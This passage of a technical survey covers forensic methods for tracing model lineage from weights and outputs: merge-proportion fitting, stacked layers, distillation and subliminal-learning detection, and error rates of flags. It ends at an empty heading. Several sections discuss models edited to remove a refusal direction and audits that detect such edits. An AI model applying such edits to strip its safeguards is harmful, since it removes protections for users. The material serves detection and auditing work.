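Ordinary least squares can be used to estimate the proportions in which a merge combines its parents, but Bin Adil and Aamir found that its output was noise. The parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model, with cosine similarities of 0.99 or more between their weights, so almost everything in those weights is shared and doesn't help determine the proportions.

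Suppose the base has length 100, and two task vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the base. The maker combines 60% of parent A with 40% of parent B. Least squares works from these dot products:

```
                       raw weights     base subtracted
A · A                   10,001.0            1.0
B · B                   10,001.0            1.0
A · B                   10,000.0            0.0
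merge · A               10,000.6            0.6
merge · B               10,000.4            0.4
```

In the raw weights, the proportions appear only in the sixth digit. Errors of one part in 100,000 could turn both of the last two values into 10,000.5, which would change the answer to 50/50. After subtraction, errors of the same relative size would hardly matter. Exact arithmetic would give 60/40 with or without subtraction, so the main benefit of subtracting the base is that it removes the large shared part before calculation errors can obscure the small informative part.

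Requiring the proportions to sum to one is what permits the subtraction. If they do, x₀ equals α₀x₀ + α₁x₀ + α₂x₀ + …, and subtracting it from both sides leaves

y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

When x₀ is the base, the terms in brackets are task vectors. Here is an example with four weights:

```
              weights                         minus base
base        5.00   −4.00    3.00    2.00
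parent A    5.10   −4.00    3.00    2.20      0.10   0      0      0.20
parent B    5.00   −3.80    2.90    2.00      0      0.20  −0.10   0
merge       5.06   −3.92    2.96    2.12      0.06   0.08  −0.04   0.12
```

The two task vectors are perpendicular, so the examiner can find each parent's proportion separately by dividing two dot products. For parent A, the dot product of the merge's difference with A's task vector is 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.03, and the dot product of A's task vector with itself is 0.05, so A's proportion is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. The same calculation for B gives 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, which leaves zero for the base.

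If the task vectors overlap, the examiner has to solve for all the proportions together, which works well if the overlap is moderate. The overlap is usually moderate, judging by the low cosine similarities that Qi and colleagues found between independently trained fine-tunes. modelDNA warns the user when the correlation between two task vectors exceeds 0.95.

The tool can do this fit on its sampled weights, because a linear merge combines them in the same proportions as the full weights.

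### How much a second parent must improve the fit

A good fit isn't enough to show that a model is a merge. Because the base dominates every model in the family, almost any mixture of relatives has a cosine near 1 with the suspect. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure the gain, the share of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. The gain is 1 in the four-weight example because the mixture fits perfectly.

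The reference values for gain are near 1 for an exact merge, about 0.4 for a merge that its maker then fine-tuned, and about 0.25 for an "impostor", an ordinary fine-tune that is only a sibling of a candidate. The tool reports a merge when the gain is at least 0.30. Below that, it still prints the proportions but labels the result "ambiguous" or "single parent".

Geometry alone can produce the impostor's 0.25, which Bin Adil and Aamir attribute to chance. Suppose a suspect and two candidates are unrelated fine-tunes of one base, with perpendicular task vectors of length 1. The squared distance from the suspect to either candidate is 2. The squared distance to the midpoint of the candidates is 1.5, a quarter less, because averaging the candidates moves the result towards the common base.

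If the gain uses squared distances, which fits the published figures, a third sibling among the candidates would raise it to 0.33, and the tool would report a merge where there was none. Adding the base to the candidates prevents this. The base is at a squared distance of only 1, and mixing in unrelated siblings can't reduce that distance, so the gain falls to zero.

### Three tests against published recipes

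Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three Mistral-based models whose makers had documented how they made them. The first, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tunes in proportions that vary with depth. Its maker published five values of t for each kind of matrix and interpolated between them across the 32 layers:

| | First layer | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
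| Attention | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| MLP | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

When modelDNA fitted each layer separately, its proportions followed both the attention and MLP curves, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.970. The largest error for attention was 0.048. The only visible error in the MLP curve was in the first layer, where the parents are almost identical, so no method could determine the proportions. The tool also correctly detected that the normalization vectors didn't follow the curves, since the recipe merges them at a constant 0.5.

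A single fit to the whole model gave proportions of 0.644 and 0.356 and a gain of 0.78, which was enough to report a merge. But those proportions aren't in the recipe, and both published curves average 0.5. The fit presumably gave more weight to the parts of the model where the parents differ most. An examiner who reports one pair of proportions for such a merge would be giving an average that the maker didn't set.

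The second model, Monarch-7B, combines three closely related fine-tunes using DARE and the TIES sign vote, at a density of 0.6:

| Ingredient | Published proportion | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Parent 2 | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Parent 3 | 0.30 | 0.291 |
| Base | – | −0.01 |

The largest error was 0.011, yet the tool labelled the result "ambiguous" because the gain was only 0.219. DARE's random deletions leave an error that no mixture of the parents can remove. Lowering the threshold to catch this merge would also misclassify ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking at the pattern of the leftover error instead, since DARE's deletions, unlike later fine-tuning, depend on the parents' task vectors.

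Two of Monarch's parents had task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, which triggered the warning. Two vectors of equal length with that correlation still differ by about 16% of their length, which was enough to separate them using a large sample of weights. Closer relatives, such as consecutive checkpoints of one training run, could differ by less than the rounding error. The examiner could then recover their combined share but not how the maker divided it between them.

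The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a descendant of Monarch-7B. Given Monarch and two decoys, the tool assigned a proportion of 1.000 to Monarch and roughly zero to the decoys, correctly identifying a single parent. The examiner would have to run the analysis again on Monarch to find the earlier merge.

The results are encouraging, but three models are too few to show how often the method fails. None is a plain TIES merge, and none combines more than three parents.

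A merge between a fine-tuned model and its base should be especially easy to recognize. Combining 60% of the fine-tuned weights, W + τ, with 40% of the base weights, W, gives W + 0.6τ, so the merged model differs from the base in the same direction as the fine-tuned model, but only 60% as much. A disputed release from 2026 may be such a case. In a complaint on GitHub, 00INDEX (2026), posting for the developer of the Nex models, describes a 397-billion-weight model from Rio de Janeiro's city government as roughly 60% Nex and 40% Qwen. An earlier version of the model's card described it as further training of Qwen, according to AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026). The revised card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, confirms that the model is a merge of the two.

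### Missing parents and later training

The fit can only divide a model among the candidates the examiner supplies. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool AlphaMonarch's grandparents but left out Monarch, it assigned one grandparent a proportion of 0.44. The gain was too low for the tool to report a merge, but someone who looked only at the proportions could have mistaken them for the actual merge recipe.

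A missing ingredient can also go unnoticed when the gain is high. Suppose a maker combines 50% of A, 30% of B and 20% of C, with perpendicular task vectors of equal length, and the examiner doesn't know about C. If the base is among the candidates, the fit gives A and B their correct shares and assigns C's 20% to the base. The gain, in squared distances, is still about 0.89. If the base isn't among the candidates, the fit splits C's share between A and B, giving 60% and 40%, because the proportions must sum to one. A large share for the base can therefore mean either that the maker scaled down the task vectors or that a parent is missing from the candidates. The leftover error helps to distinguish these cases, because in a purely linear merge with a complete list of parents it should be no larger than rounding error.

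Training after the merge lowers the gain too. For an equal merge of two such parents, training that moves the weights by f task-vector lengths in a new direction reduces the gain to 0.5/(0.5 + f²). The gain is 0.40 at f = 0.87 and falls below the 0.30 threshold once f exceeds 1.08. A light preference-training stage would barely lower it, but a heavy supervised stage could push a genuine merge below the threshold. The estimated proportions should stay roughly right if the later change is perpendicular to the task vectors, but if the maker trained on data like a parent's, the estimate would count some of that change toward the parent's share.

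### Tensors copied whole from one parent

Some merges involve no averaging. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined two 671-billion-weight DeepSeek models, the general model V3-0324 and R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers have 256 alternative MLP blocks, called routed experts, and a small router picks 8 of them for each token.

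Their general method merges a tensor only if it belongs to a chosen set and differs between the parents by more than a threshold δ:

- If both conditions hold, the new tensor is λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂.
- Otherwise, it is an exact copy of the tensor in the parent chosen as the base.

Klagges and colleagues built and released DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, a merge of R1 and V3-0324. All 14,848 of its routed experts, spread across 58 layers, come from R1, and everything else, including the attention matrices, shared experts and routers, comes from V3-0324.

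An examiner with both parents can recover this recipe by comparing tensor hashes. If the maker kept the number format, every tensor should exactly match one of the parents, and no separate training run would produce such matches. Only tensors that are identical in both parents are ambiguous. Without R1 as a candidate, the examiner would see only that the routed experts had changed from V3-0324, and might conclude that someone had fully fine-tuned them and frozen the rest.

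With the threshold version, if the examiner also sorts the tensors in the chosen set by how much the parents differ, those below some value should be exact copies and those above it should be mixtures. That value is an estimate of δ.

Behaviour would be a poor guide to the proportions in these models, because two merges with almost the same proportions could behave quite differently. R1 ends its reasoning with a special marker, and V3-0324 doesn't use one. When Klagges and colleagues varied the proportions, merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced the marker, and those with less generally didn't.

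### Duplicated and stacked layers

A maker can also build a deeper model by repeating layers or stacking layers from several models, which practitioners call a passthrough merge or "frankenmerge". For example, placing layers 1–24 of a 32-layer model before layers 9–32 of the same model gives 48 layers, with layers 9–24 appearing twice. modelDNA does not attempt to decompose such models, because it compares each layer only with layers at the same depth.

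An examiner can instead compare every layer of the suspect with every layer of each candidate. In this example, that takes 48 × 32 = 1,536 comparisons for each kind of matrix. Layer 25 of the suspect should match layer 9 of the original, layer 26 should match layer 10, and so on. On a grid, the matches form two diagonal lines, and the maker joined the pieces where one line stops and the other begins. Further training would lower the cosines of matching layers, but they should remain far above the near-zero values of unrelated layers unless the training was very heavy.

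modelDNA's stored fingerprints aren't suitable for this search. The sampling positions depend on the layer number, so samples from layers 9 and 25 come from different places in their matrices. The examiner would need to sample both models again at matching positions, or download the layers in full.

### Comparing how merged models process text

Several methods look for a merge's parents by running the models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, gave 200 prompts to two models and recorded the activations in the 18th layer. For each model, they built a table K of how similar every prompt's activations are to every other prompt's, after subtracting the average activations. The score, known as centred kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine between the two tables:

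CKA = (K · K′) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

The similarity score is 1 if the prompts have the same relation to each other in both models, and reordering a model's coordinates doesn't change it. Unrelated models scored 0.24 on average against Llama-2-7B.

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "never" and "always" in a statement about parallel lines. It measures how the change shifts each attention head's pattern, keeps the three largest singular values of each shift, and compares models by CKA across 60 pairs.

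Both papers tested the same two combined models. EvoLLM-JP-7B is a weighted merge of three models with the same architecture. FuseLLM-7B combines Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT through their outputs, so their architectures can differ.

| Comparison | EvoLLM-JP and its three parents | FuseLLM and Llama-2 | FuseLLM and OpenLLaMA | FuseLLM and MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the weights | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
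| REEF | 0.94–0.96 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| AttnDiff | 0.96–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

For the weighted merge, the high scores show that the models are related, but neither paper tested a sibling that the maker hadn't used. Any other fine-tune of the same base would probably score almost as high. *FNF* (2026) and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also report that their methods link EvoLLM-JP to its parents, so the evidence for four methods on weight merges comes largely from this one model. None of these scores gives the proportions, but an examiner can get those from the weights. Activation methods are more useful when a maker has reordered the weights to disguise them. REEF still scored 1 after such reordering, while the weight cosine fell to zero, so REEF could help find candidates.

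Only Llama-2, which evidently supplied the starting weights, can be identified from FuseLLM's weights. Before the fusion, Llama-2 should already have had about the same scores with the other two sources as FuseLLM has, 0.62 to 0.80. Both papers nevertheless take these scores as evidence that their methods detect those sources too. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so REEF's unrounded score of 0.9996 puts FuseLLM within 1.6° of Llama-2, and its score of 0.67 puts FuseLLM about 48° from OpenLLaMA. If all the comparisons used the same prompts and layer, Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA must then be 46° to 50° apart, which is a score of 0.65 to 0.69. The same reasoning gives a score of at least 0.74 for AttnDiff.

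Zhang, Liu and colleagues elsewhere call the similarity between Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA low, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Regardless, a score of 0.67 can't show that FuseLLM learned from OpenLLaMA unless it is clearly higher than the score of an unfused Llama-2, and neither paper makes that comparison for FuseLLM.

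## Why distillation leaves no trace of the teacher

An examiner can measure each parent's share in a merge because the maker computed the merge from the parents' weights. A distilled student has no such share of its teacher, because its training starts from its own weights and uses text that the teacher wrote.

### What the teacher contributes

In the usual form of distillation, the maker sends prompts to the teacher, collects its answers and runs supervised training on them. Each step changes the student's weights θ by

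θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, ℓ is the loss (how badly the student predicts that answer) and η is the learning rate. The teacher enters the formula only through y. If a person had typed the same answers, the same training run would have produced identical weights, so no analysis of those weights could tell the two cases apart.

An examiner can't predict a distilled student's ΔW from other models' weights. Doing so would require the teacher's answers, the order in which the student trained on them, and the training settings. The teacher's matrices often have different shapes from the student's.

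Comparing a student's weights directly with those of an unrelated teacher does not reveal distillation. The student's weights can still contain information about the teacher, because they determine the student's outputs, and several methods can identify a teacher from outputs. Bin Adil and Aamir's conclusion that distillation is invisible to every weight-space method is therefore right for direct comparison, but too strong if it means that the weights contain no information about the teacher.

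### The case of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on answers from its reasoning model R1. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights started from Qwen2.5-Math models of the same sizes.

An examiner could compare the released weights with the Qwen family and should find the base model. Subtracting the base weights would then show that training changed the model broadly. Zhu and colleagues found only 2.8% of the smaller model's weights unchanged, which fits heavy supervised training or continued pretraining. They list the base only as "Qwen-1.5B", so if they subtracted the general version, part of the change came from Qwen's own mathematical training.

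The link to R1 comes from DeepSeek's statement, not from this evidence. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, and the small Qwen models have no experts to compare with its own. The same training on another reasoning model's answers would also leave the same kind of difference in the weights.

Weights can still link later models to that documented distillation, though. Another group trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview from the distilled model by reinforcement learning, and Zhu and colleagues found that 53.8% of its stored weights are identical to the distilled model's. An examiner who found an undocumented model that close to DeepSeek's distilled model could report that it descends from a student of R1.

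### Students that contain the teacher's weights

Some developers make the student by removing parts of the teacher and then training what remains to imitate the original. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes three such students in its tests, the BK-SDM image generators, whose developers removed blocks from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

Removing layers leaves the others recognizable. If a maker deletes layers 17–24 of a 32-layer teacher, the student's layers 1–16 match the teacher's layers 1–16, and the student's layers 17–24 match the teacher's layers 25–32. The search described for stacked layers would find this pattern.

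A maker can also remove neurons from the MLP step. Each neuron has a row in the matrix that widens the vector and a column in the down matrix. The examiner can compare every row of the student with every row of the teacher. In a model of Mistral-7B's size, each row has 4,096 numbers and each layer of the teacher has 14,336 neurons. If the rows were random, the best match for an unrelated row would have a cosine of only about 0.07, so a surviving neuron should stand out even after considerable training. The same neurons should also match in the columns of the down matrix, which gives the examiner a second check.

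If the maker also narrowed the residual stream, the rows have different lengths. The examiner can then start with the embedding matrix, which has one column for each coordinate of the stream. Matching the two models' columns over the tokens they share shows which coordinates the maker kept, and the examiner can restrict the other comparisons to those coordinates.

A student can also start from a full copy of the teacher. Subtracting the teacher's weights from the student's then identifies the teacher as the base and leaves an ordinary training update. With a full or partial copy, the match proves that the student contains weights from the teacher. It doesn't prove distillation, because pruning a model and then training it on ordinary text to repair it would leave the same match.

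### When teacher and student share a base

A fainter trace is possible when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student's base model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) relies on a theorem that one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher.

A simple version of the argument uses a student that minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the teacher's weight difference from the base. If Δ is small, it changes the outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J lists how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student's first step is then ηJᵀJΔ, and its dot product with Δ is

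Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Suppose the base has two weights, both zero, the teacher's are (3, 4), and the output is simply the first weight. The student's first step is (3η, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the teacher's change.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only the first step of training. A small positive cosine would also be weak evidence, because separately made fine-tunes of the same base can have one too.

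Egan and colleagues use the theorem to look for a trait of the teacher instead. They study subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's preference, such as a liking for owls, from text that has nothing to do with it. In their method, STIFLE, one teacher writes several datasets, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the base. The trait should appear in every weight update to about the same degree, while skills vary with the task. The method therefore computes

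û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average update and S measures how the updates vary. Suppose the trait contributes 1 to the average with a variance of 0.01, while an independent skill contributes 10 with a variance of 25. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.4 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait.

In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, STIFLE recovered animal preferences without the trait being specified in advance. An outside examiner could rarely use it, because it needs several students of the same teacher and most disputes concern one release. It also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so the examiner has to check by amplifying that direction in the model and seeing what changes.

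*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) needs only one student and identifies the trait from that student's LoRA update. In both studies, however, the teacher was the base model itself with a system prompt that gave it a preference. The studies show that a weight update can reveal what a teacher was like, but they don't test whether it can reveal which company's model the teacher was. An inherited trait also doesn't prove that the teacher and student share a base, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that traits can pass between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures.

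### Inferring the training text from the weights

Training text affects a model's weights no matter who wrote it, so an examiner might recognize the teacher's text without being able to identify the teacher. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained two LoRAs on each of 18 datasets and summarized each weight update in 48 numbers based on its size and singular values. A classifier given one example LoRA from each dataset matched every remaining LoRA to the right dataset.

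The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar data. When Rane withheld a dataset and tested only whether the classifier could identify its subject area, accuracy was 42%, compared with 20% by chance, and the more conservative confidence interval (19–64%) includes 20%. The statistics also depend on the LoRA's settings. For example, the classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters "medical", although only one was. An examiner could train the base model on answers from each suspected teacher and see which result best matches the released weights, but would have to guess the maker's training recipe.

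Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimate how much each of several known sources contributed to a model's training data. The method works as follows:

1. Construct intermediate models between the base and the fine-tuned model, for instance at evenly spaced points on a straight line.
2. At each point, calculate how a sample text from each source would change the weights.
3. Measure how well that change points towards the fine-tuned model.
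4. Convert the averages for the sources into proportions.

The best versions of the method estimated each source's share of the training data with an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, two small older models. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 0.154. The sources were categories such as news topics, but an examiner could in principle use different teachers' answers as the sources instead. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) similarly uses weights to pick out public text that resembles the hidden training data. Both methods weaken the claim that distillation leaves no trace in the weights, though neither study tried to identify a teacher.

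### Detecting a teacher from outputs

The most developed methods run the suspect model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from each candidate teacher and measure how much better the student predicts them than an earlier checkpoint does:

score = loss under the earlier checkpoint − loss under the student

Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.10 under the checkpoint and 0.80 under the student, and teacher B's have 0.70 and 0.60. B's answers have the lower loss under the student, but the loss fell more on A's (0.30 against 0.10), so the method picks A.

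If the checkpoint is the student's base, comparing its loss on the candidate's text with the student's is close to a weight test. WARP's measurements, averaged along a straight line from base to student before they are normalized, equal the fall in loss divided by the length of the weight difference. Both methods therefore measure how far the weights moved in the direction that the candidate's text would have pushed them.

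Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five tags, and compares the student's counts with those of each candidate teacher. It then corrects for how similar the candidates are to one another. Shi and colleagues, who worked on image models, use the student's weights to generate test inputs and choose the teacher whose outputs are closest to the student's. *Poster* (2026) trains two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and one on reference answers, and checks which set the suspect model resembles.

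| Method | Access to the student | Other material needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Probabilities it gives to text | Earlier checkpoint, candidates' answers | Right teacher for all 19 students trained for the test and 7 released models |
| Jang and colleagues | Text | Candidates' text | Right teacher for all 14 released models |
| Shi and colleagues | Weights | Candidates' outputs | 75–89% correct for image classifiers with 100 inputs, 100% for 10 image generators |
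| *Poster* | Probabilities it gives to text | Teacher's reasoning, reference answers, comparison models | Full separation of the comparison models |

Two more designs rely on outputs. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether the teacher scores the suspect's answers higher than those of independent models. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) trains mixture-of-experts imitations of the teacher and the suspect and compares which experts they use.

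Choosing the best candidate is easier than deciding whether distillation took place at all. Using a threshold to decide this, Rawat and colleagues detected distillation in 13 of their 19 students and six of the seven released models. They also tested the method with the true teacher removed from the candidates. It made no false identifications when the threshold had been set on other students of that teacher, but five in 19 cases when it had been set on different teachers. A dispute over a new teacher would resemble the second case.

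The method also requires the teacher's reasoning text. With only R1's final answers, it failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the released students. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so an outsider would often lack this text.

The choice of earlier checkpoint can also make the result misleading. Jang and colleagues applied Rawat and colleagues' method to 12 descendants of the R1-distilled models. On mathematics prompts, it identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 when they compared the models with the original Qwen base, but for only three when they used the distilled parent, because that comparison cancels out the effect of distillation. SCOUT avoids this problem. It identified R1 for all 12 on both mathematics and conversation prompts, even though ten had been trained further without any new R1 answers.

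SCOUT is less precise when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher, and later supervised training can erase the signal. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that the maker may have used a teacher even if the method doesn't detect it. Shi and colleagues' method becomes unreliable when imitating the teacher makes up less than half of the training objective.

A positive result is possible even if the maker never queried the teacher. In Rawat and colleagues' tests, 32 training examples were enough to reveal the teacher, and a maker could pick up that many from a public dataset. It is also unclear which model the method would identify if one wrote the answers and another rewrote them.

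### What evidence each allegation needs

"They distilled our model" can refer to several different acts, and each needs its own evidence:

| Allegation | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|
| The student is a copy or fine-tune of the teacher | Weights of both models |
| The maker cut the student down from the teacher | Weights of both, compared layer by layer or neuron by neuron |
| The maker trained the student on the teacher's answers | Student's outputs, candidates' outputs and preferably the student's base |
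| The maker collected the answers through the teacher's paid service | The provider's access logs |
| The maker had no permission to use the answers | Contracts, terms of service and training records |

According to Rawat and colleagues, AI companies mainly detect distillation from details in access logs, such as request metadata and linked IP addresses. These logs can show who collected the teacher's answers, but not which released model learned from them. To help identify that model, a provider can mark its outputs in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the teacher's words so that a student trained on them will show a detectable bias.

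Weights can also help to clear a maker accused of distillation. If a released model is an exact merge of models that all predate the alleged teacher, or differs from one such earlier model only by an orthogonalization, its maker cannot have trained it on that teacher's answers.

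## Turning test results into a verdict with an error rate

Each test described so far checks for one method. An examiner with an undocumented model doesn't know which method was used, so they need to know what order to run the tests in and roughly how often the result will be wrong.

### The order of the tests

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does one base model match clearly better than the others? | Go to 2 | Try shifted layers and the invariant statistics described below. If they fail too, stop |
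| 2 | After undoing format conversions, does every tensor match one in a known model? | Report a copy, a quantized copy or a merge of whole tensors | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Does ΔW have singular values above the noise floor? | Go to 4 | Report a change too small to classify |
| 4 | In most changed matrices, do they drop steeply to the floor at a low rank? | Go to 5 | Go to 6 |
| 5 | Do the base weights predict the rows of ΔW? | Report orthogonalization | Report a low-rank update, probably LoRA |
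| 6 | Does subtracting a close relative of the base, or a 4-bit copy of it, leave a low-rank difference? | Go back to 4 with that difference | Go to 7 |
| 7 | Does a mixture of known models, including the base, fit much better than any one of them? | Report a merge, then go back to 3 with what the mixture leaves over | Go to 8 |
| 8 | Does the strongest direction of ΔW pass the test in step 5? | Report orthogonalization combined with other changes | Report training, heavy or light |

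The examiner tests for orthogonalization and merging before testing for training because those two hypotheses predict exact numbers, which a wrong hypothesis would almost never match. Full fine-tuning predicts only a dense weight difference, which many other procedures also produce, so the examiner can identify it only by elimination. If the difference has a low rank that isn't a power of two, the examiner has reason to try step 7 as well, since merging several LoRAs also produces a low-rank difference.

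If no base matches at step 1, the examiner should abstain entirely, because there is no ΔW to test. At step 3, they can say that the maker changed the weights but not how. At step 8, they should not name a training algorithm or rule out distillation.

### Why one file can have several histories

Even perfect tests couldn't always recover what a maker did, because different procedures can produce the same file. Suppose one maker averages models A and B and then removes the direction r from the result. Another removes r from both models first and then averages them. For every edited matrix,

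(I − rrᵀ)(½A + ½B) = ½(I − rrᵀ)A + ½(I − rrᵀ)B

so the two files are identical apart from rounding. The weights can only narrow the possibilities to a class of procedures. These are the main collisions:

| Finding | Procedures that could produce it | What might separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Same low rank in many matrices | Trained LoRA; full fine-tune compressed after training; several smaller LoRAs | Intruder dimensions, which favour a trained LoRA; a published intermediate model |
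| One dominant direction per matrix | Orthogonalization; LoRA with one strong direction | Whether the base weights predict the rows |
| Dense difference | Full fine-tuning; DoRA; LoRA trained on a 4-bit copy; any change to a different base | Undoing the column rescaling; quantizing the base; trying its relatives |
| Dense difference from supervised training | Distillation; training on text that people wrote | The model's outputs, but no direct comparison of weights |
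| Most weights unchanged | Reinforcement learning; DPO; gentle supervised training; training without a master copy | A cut-off by weight size, which points to a missing master copy |
| Small differences nearly everywhere | Light fine-tuning; rounding to four bits | Quantizing the base and comparing the stored codes |

Even a separate adapter file doesn't prove that its maker trained a LoRA. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) built ten adapters without training, by measuring how a model's activations differed between contrasting prompts and writing the result into the matrices B and A. All ten stopped the model from producing coherent text, so released adapters that were made this way and work are probably rare.

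Some training methods produce weight updates too similar to tell apart, even in a controlled comparison. Nikolich and colleagues compared plain supervised training with its variants RFT and RIFT. The updates pointed in almost the same direction, and their sizes differed by less than 8%, a gap that a slightly different learning rate could explain.

### A fine-tune, a merge and a refusal edit in one file

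Suppose a maker fully fine-tunes a base W to get model A, averages A with someone else's fine-tune B, and then removes a refusal direction r from the result. With τ_A and τ_B as the two task vectors and M = ½A + ½B as the merged matrix, the differences in an edited matrix add up to

ΔW = ½τ_A + ½τ_B − rrᵀM

Let τ_A be 4% as large as W and τ_B 3%, and let the edit be a typical 1.6%. If the three parts are perpendicular, which is roughly true of unrelated changes, their squares add:

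| Part of ΔW | Size, as a share of W | Share of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of τ_A | 2.0% | 45% |
| Half of τ_B | 1.5% | 26% |
| Refusal edit | 1.6% | 29% |

The edit remains visible because its whole 1.6% lies in one direction. If the two halves of training together cover 385 directions equally, each has a singular value of only 0.13%. The leading left vector of ΔW is then close to r, and the base weights still predict the matching row almost exactly. The rank-one energy fraction that Hurtado uses would show the edit less clearly, at only about 0.29 here compared with 1 for a clean edit.

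The merge can be detected if A and B are both public. In matrices that the edit didn't touch, such as the query and key matrices, the file equals M apart from rounding, so the mixture fits almost perfectly. In the edited matrices, the mixture's squared error is 71% lower than the best single model's, far more than the 30% reduction that modelDNA requires. Subtracting M then leaves only the rank-one edit and rounding error.

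The fine-tuning is harder to recover. If A is public, the examiner can subtract W from A and start again at step 3. If A is private, the fit still gives B a share of about 50%, but the mixture removes only 36% of the squared error in the untouched matrices and 26% in the edited ones. modelDNA's threshold lies between these two figures. The remainder is a dense change, which could come from a private fine-tune or from someone who halved B's changes and trained the result further. If A had been a rank-16 LoRA, however, the remainder in the untouched matrices would have rank 16, and the examiner could recognize the LoRA despite the merge.

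The examiner can't tell whether the maker merged or edited first, as the equation for the two makers shows. If the maker had edited only A before merging, the examiner would find an edit of about half strength, much like a half-strength edit of the finished merge.

Published intermediate models can resolve some of these ambiguities. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) isolates DPO stages by subtracting the supervised model from the one trained with DPO, but it had to leave two DPO models out of its averages. One showed almost no change in the matrices under study, and the other was identical to the supervised version to four decimal places.

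### What a flag is worth

On unfamiliar model families, Hurtado's audit for missing refusals caught 90% of edited models and flagged 11% of benign ones. Neither figure is the probability that a flagged model is edited, because that also depends on how common edited models are. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are edited:

| | Edited | Not edited |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 9,900 |
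| Flagged | 90 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,179 flags (7.6%) are correct. The audit runs the models as well as examining their weights. When it used only the weights, it caught 72% at the same false-alarm rate, which would make 6.2% of the flags correct.

The number of false flags is uncertain because the 11% false-alarm rate comes from only 37 benign models. The rate's 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%, or about 300 to 2,200 false flags in this scan. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.9%. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to a review rather than a rejection.

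A flagged model is more likely to have been edited if the dispute is over a single model that someone already had grounds to suspect. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an edit by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.11, or 8.2. Even odds become 8.2 to 1, a probability of 89%. In the scan, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same flag gives a probability of only 7.6%. An examiner can multiply the ratios from two tests only if the tests' errors are independent, and tests that use the same ΔW will often be wrong about the same models.

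A tool with a perfect score on a small benchmark can also still make errors. modelDNA made no false match in 107 unrelated pairs, but a tool that wrongly matches 2.8% of unrelated pairs would have a 5% chance of the same result, since (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.9% would take about 330 independent pairs without an error.

Comparing a suspect model with many candidates raises the risk further. If each comparison has a 0.5% chance of a false match, checking one model against 37 bases gives a 17% chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent.

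Some methods calculate the probability of a coincidence instead of counting errors. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) derives p-values for the similarity of two models' weights. Its test statistic comes from an orthogonal matrix. Because the matrix's entries depend on each other, the derivation uses large deviation theory, the mathematics of very unlikely outcomes, instead of a standard test. A small p-value makes it implausible that the models are unrelated and match by chance. It does not show whether a different procedure could have left the same trace, which is the greater risk when an examiner is trying to identify the method used.

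### Classifiers trained on weights

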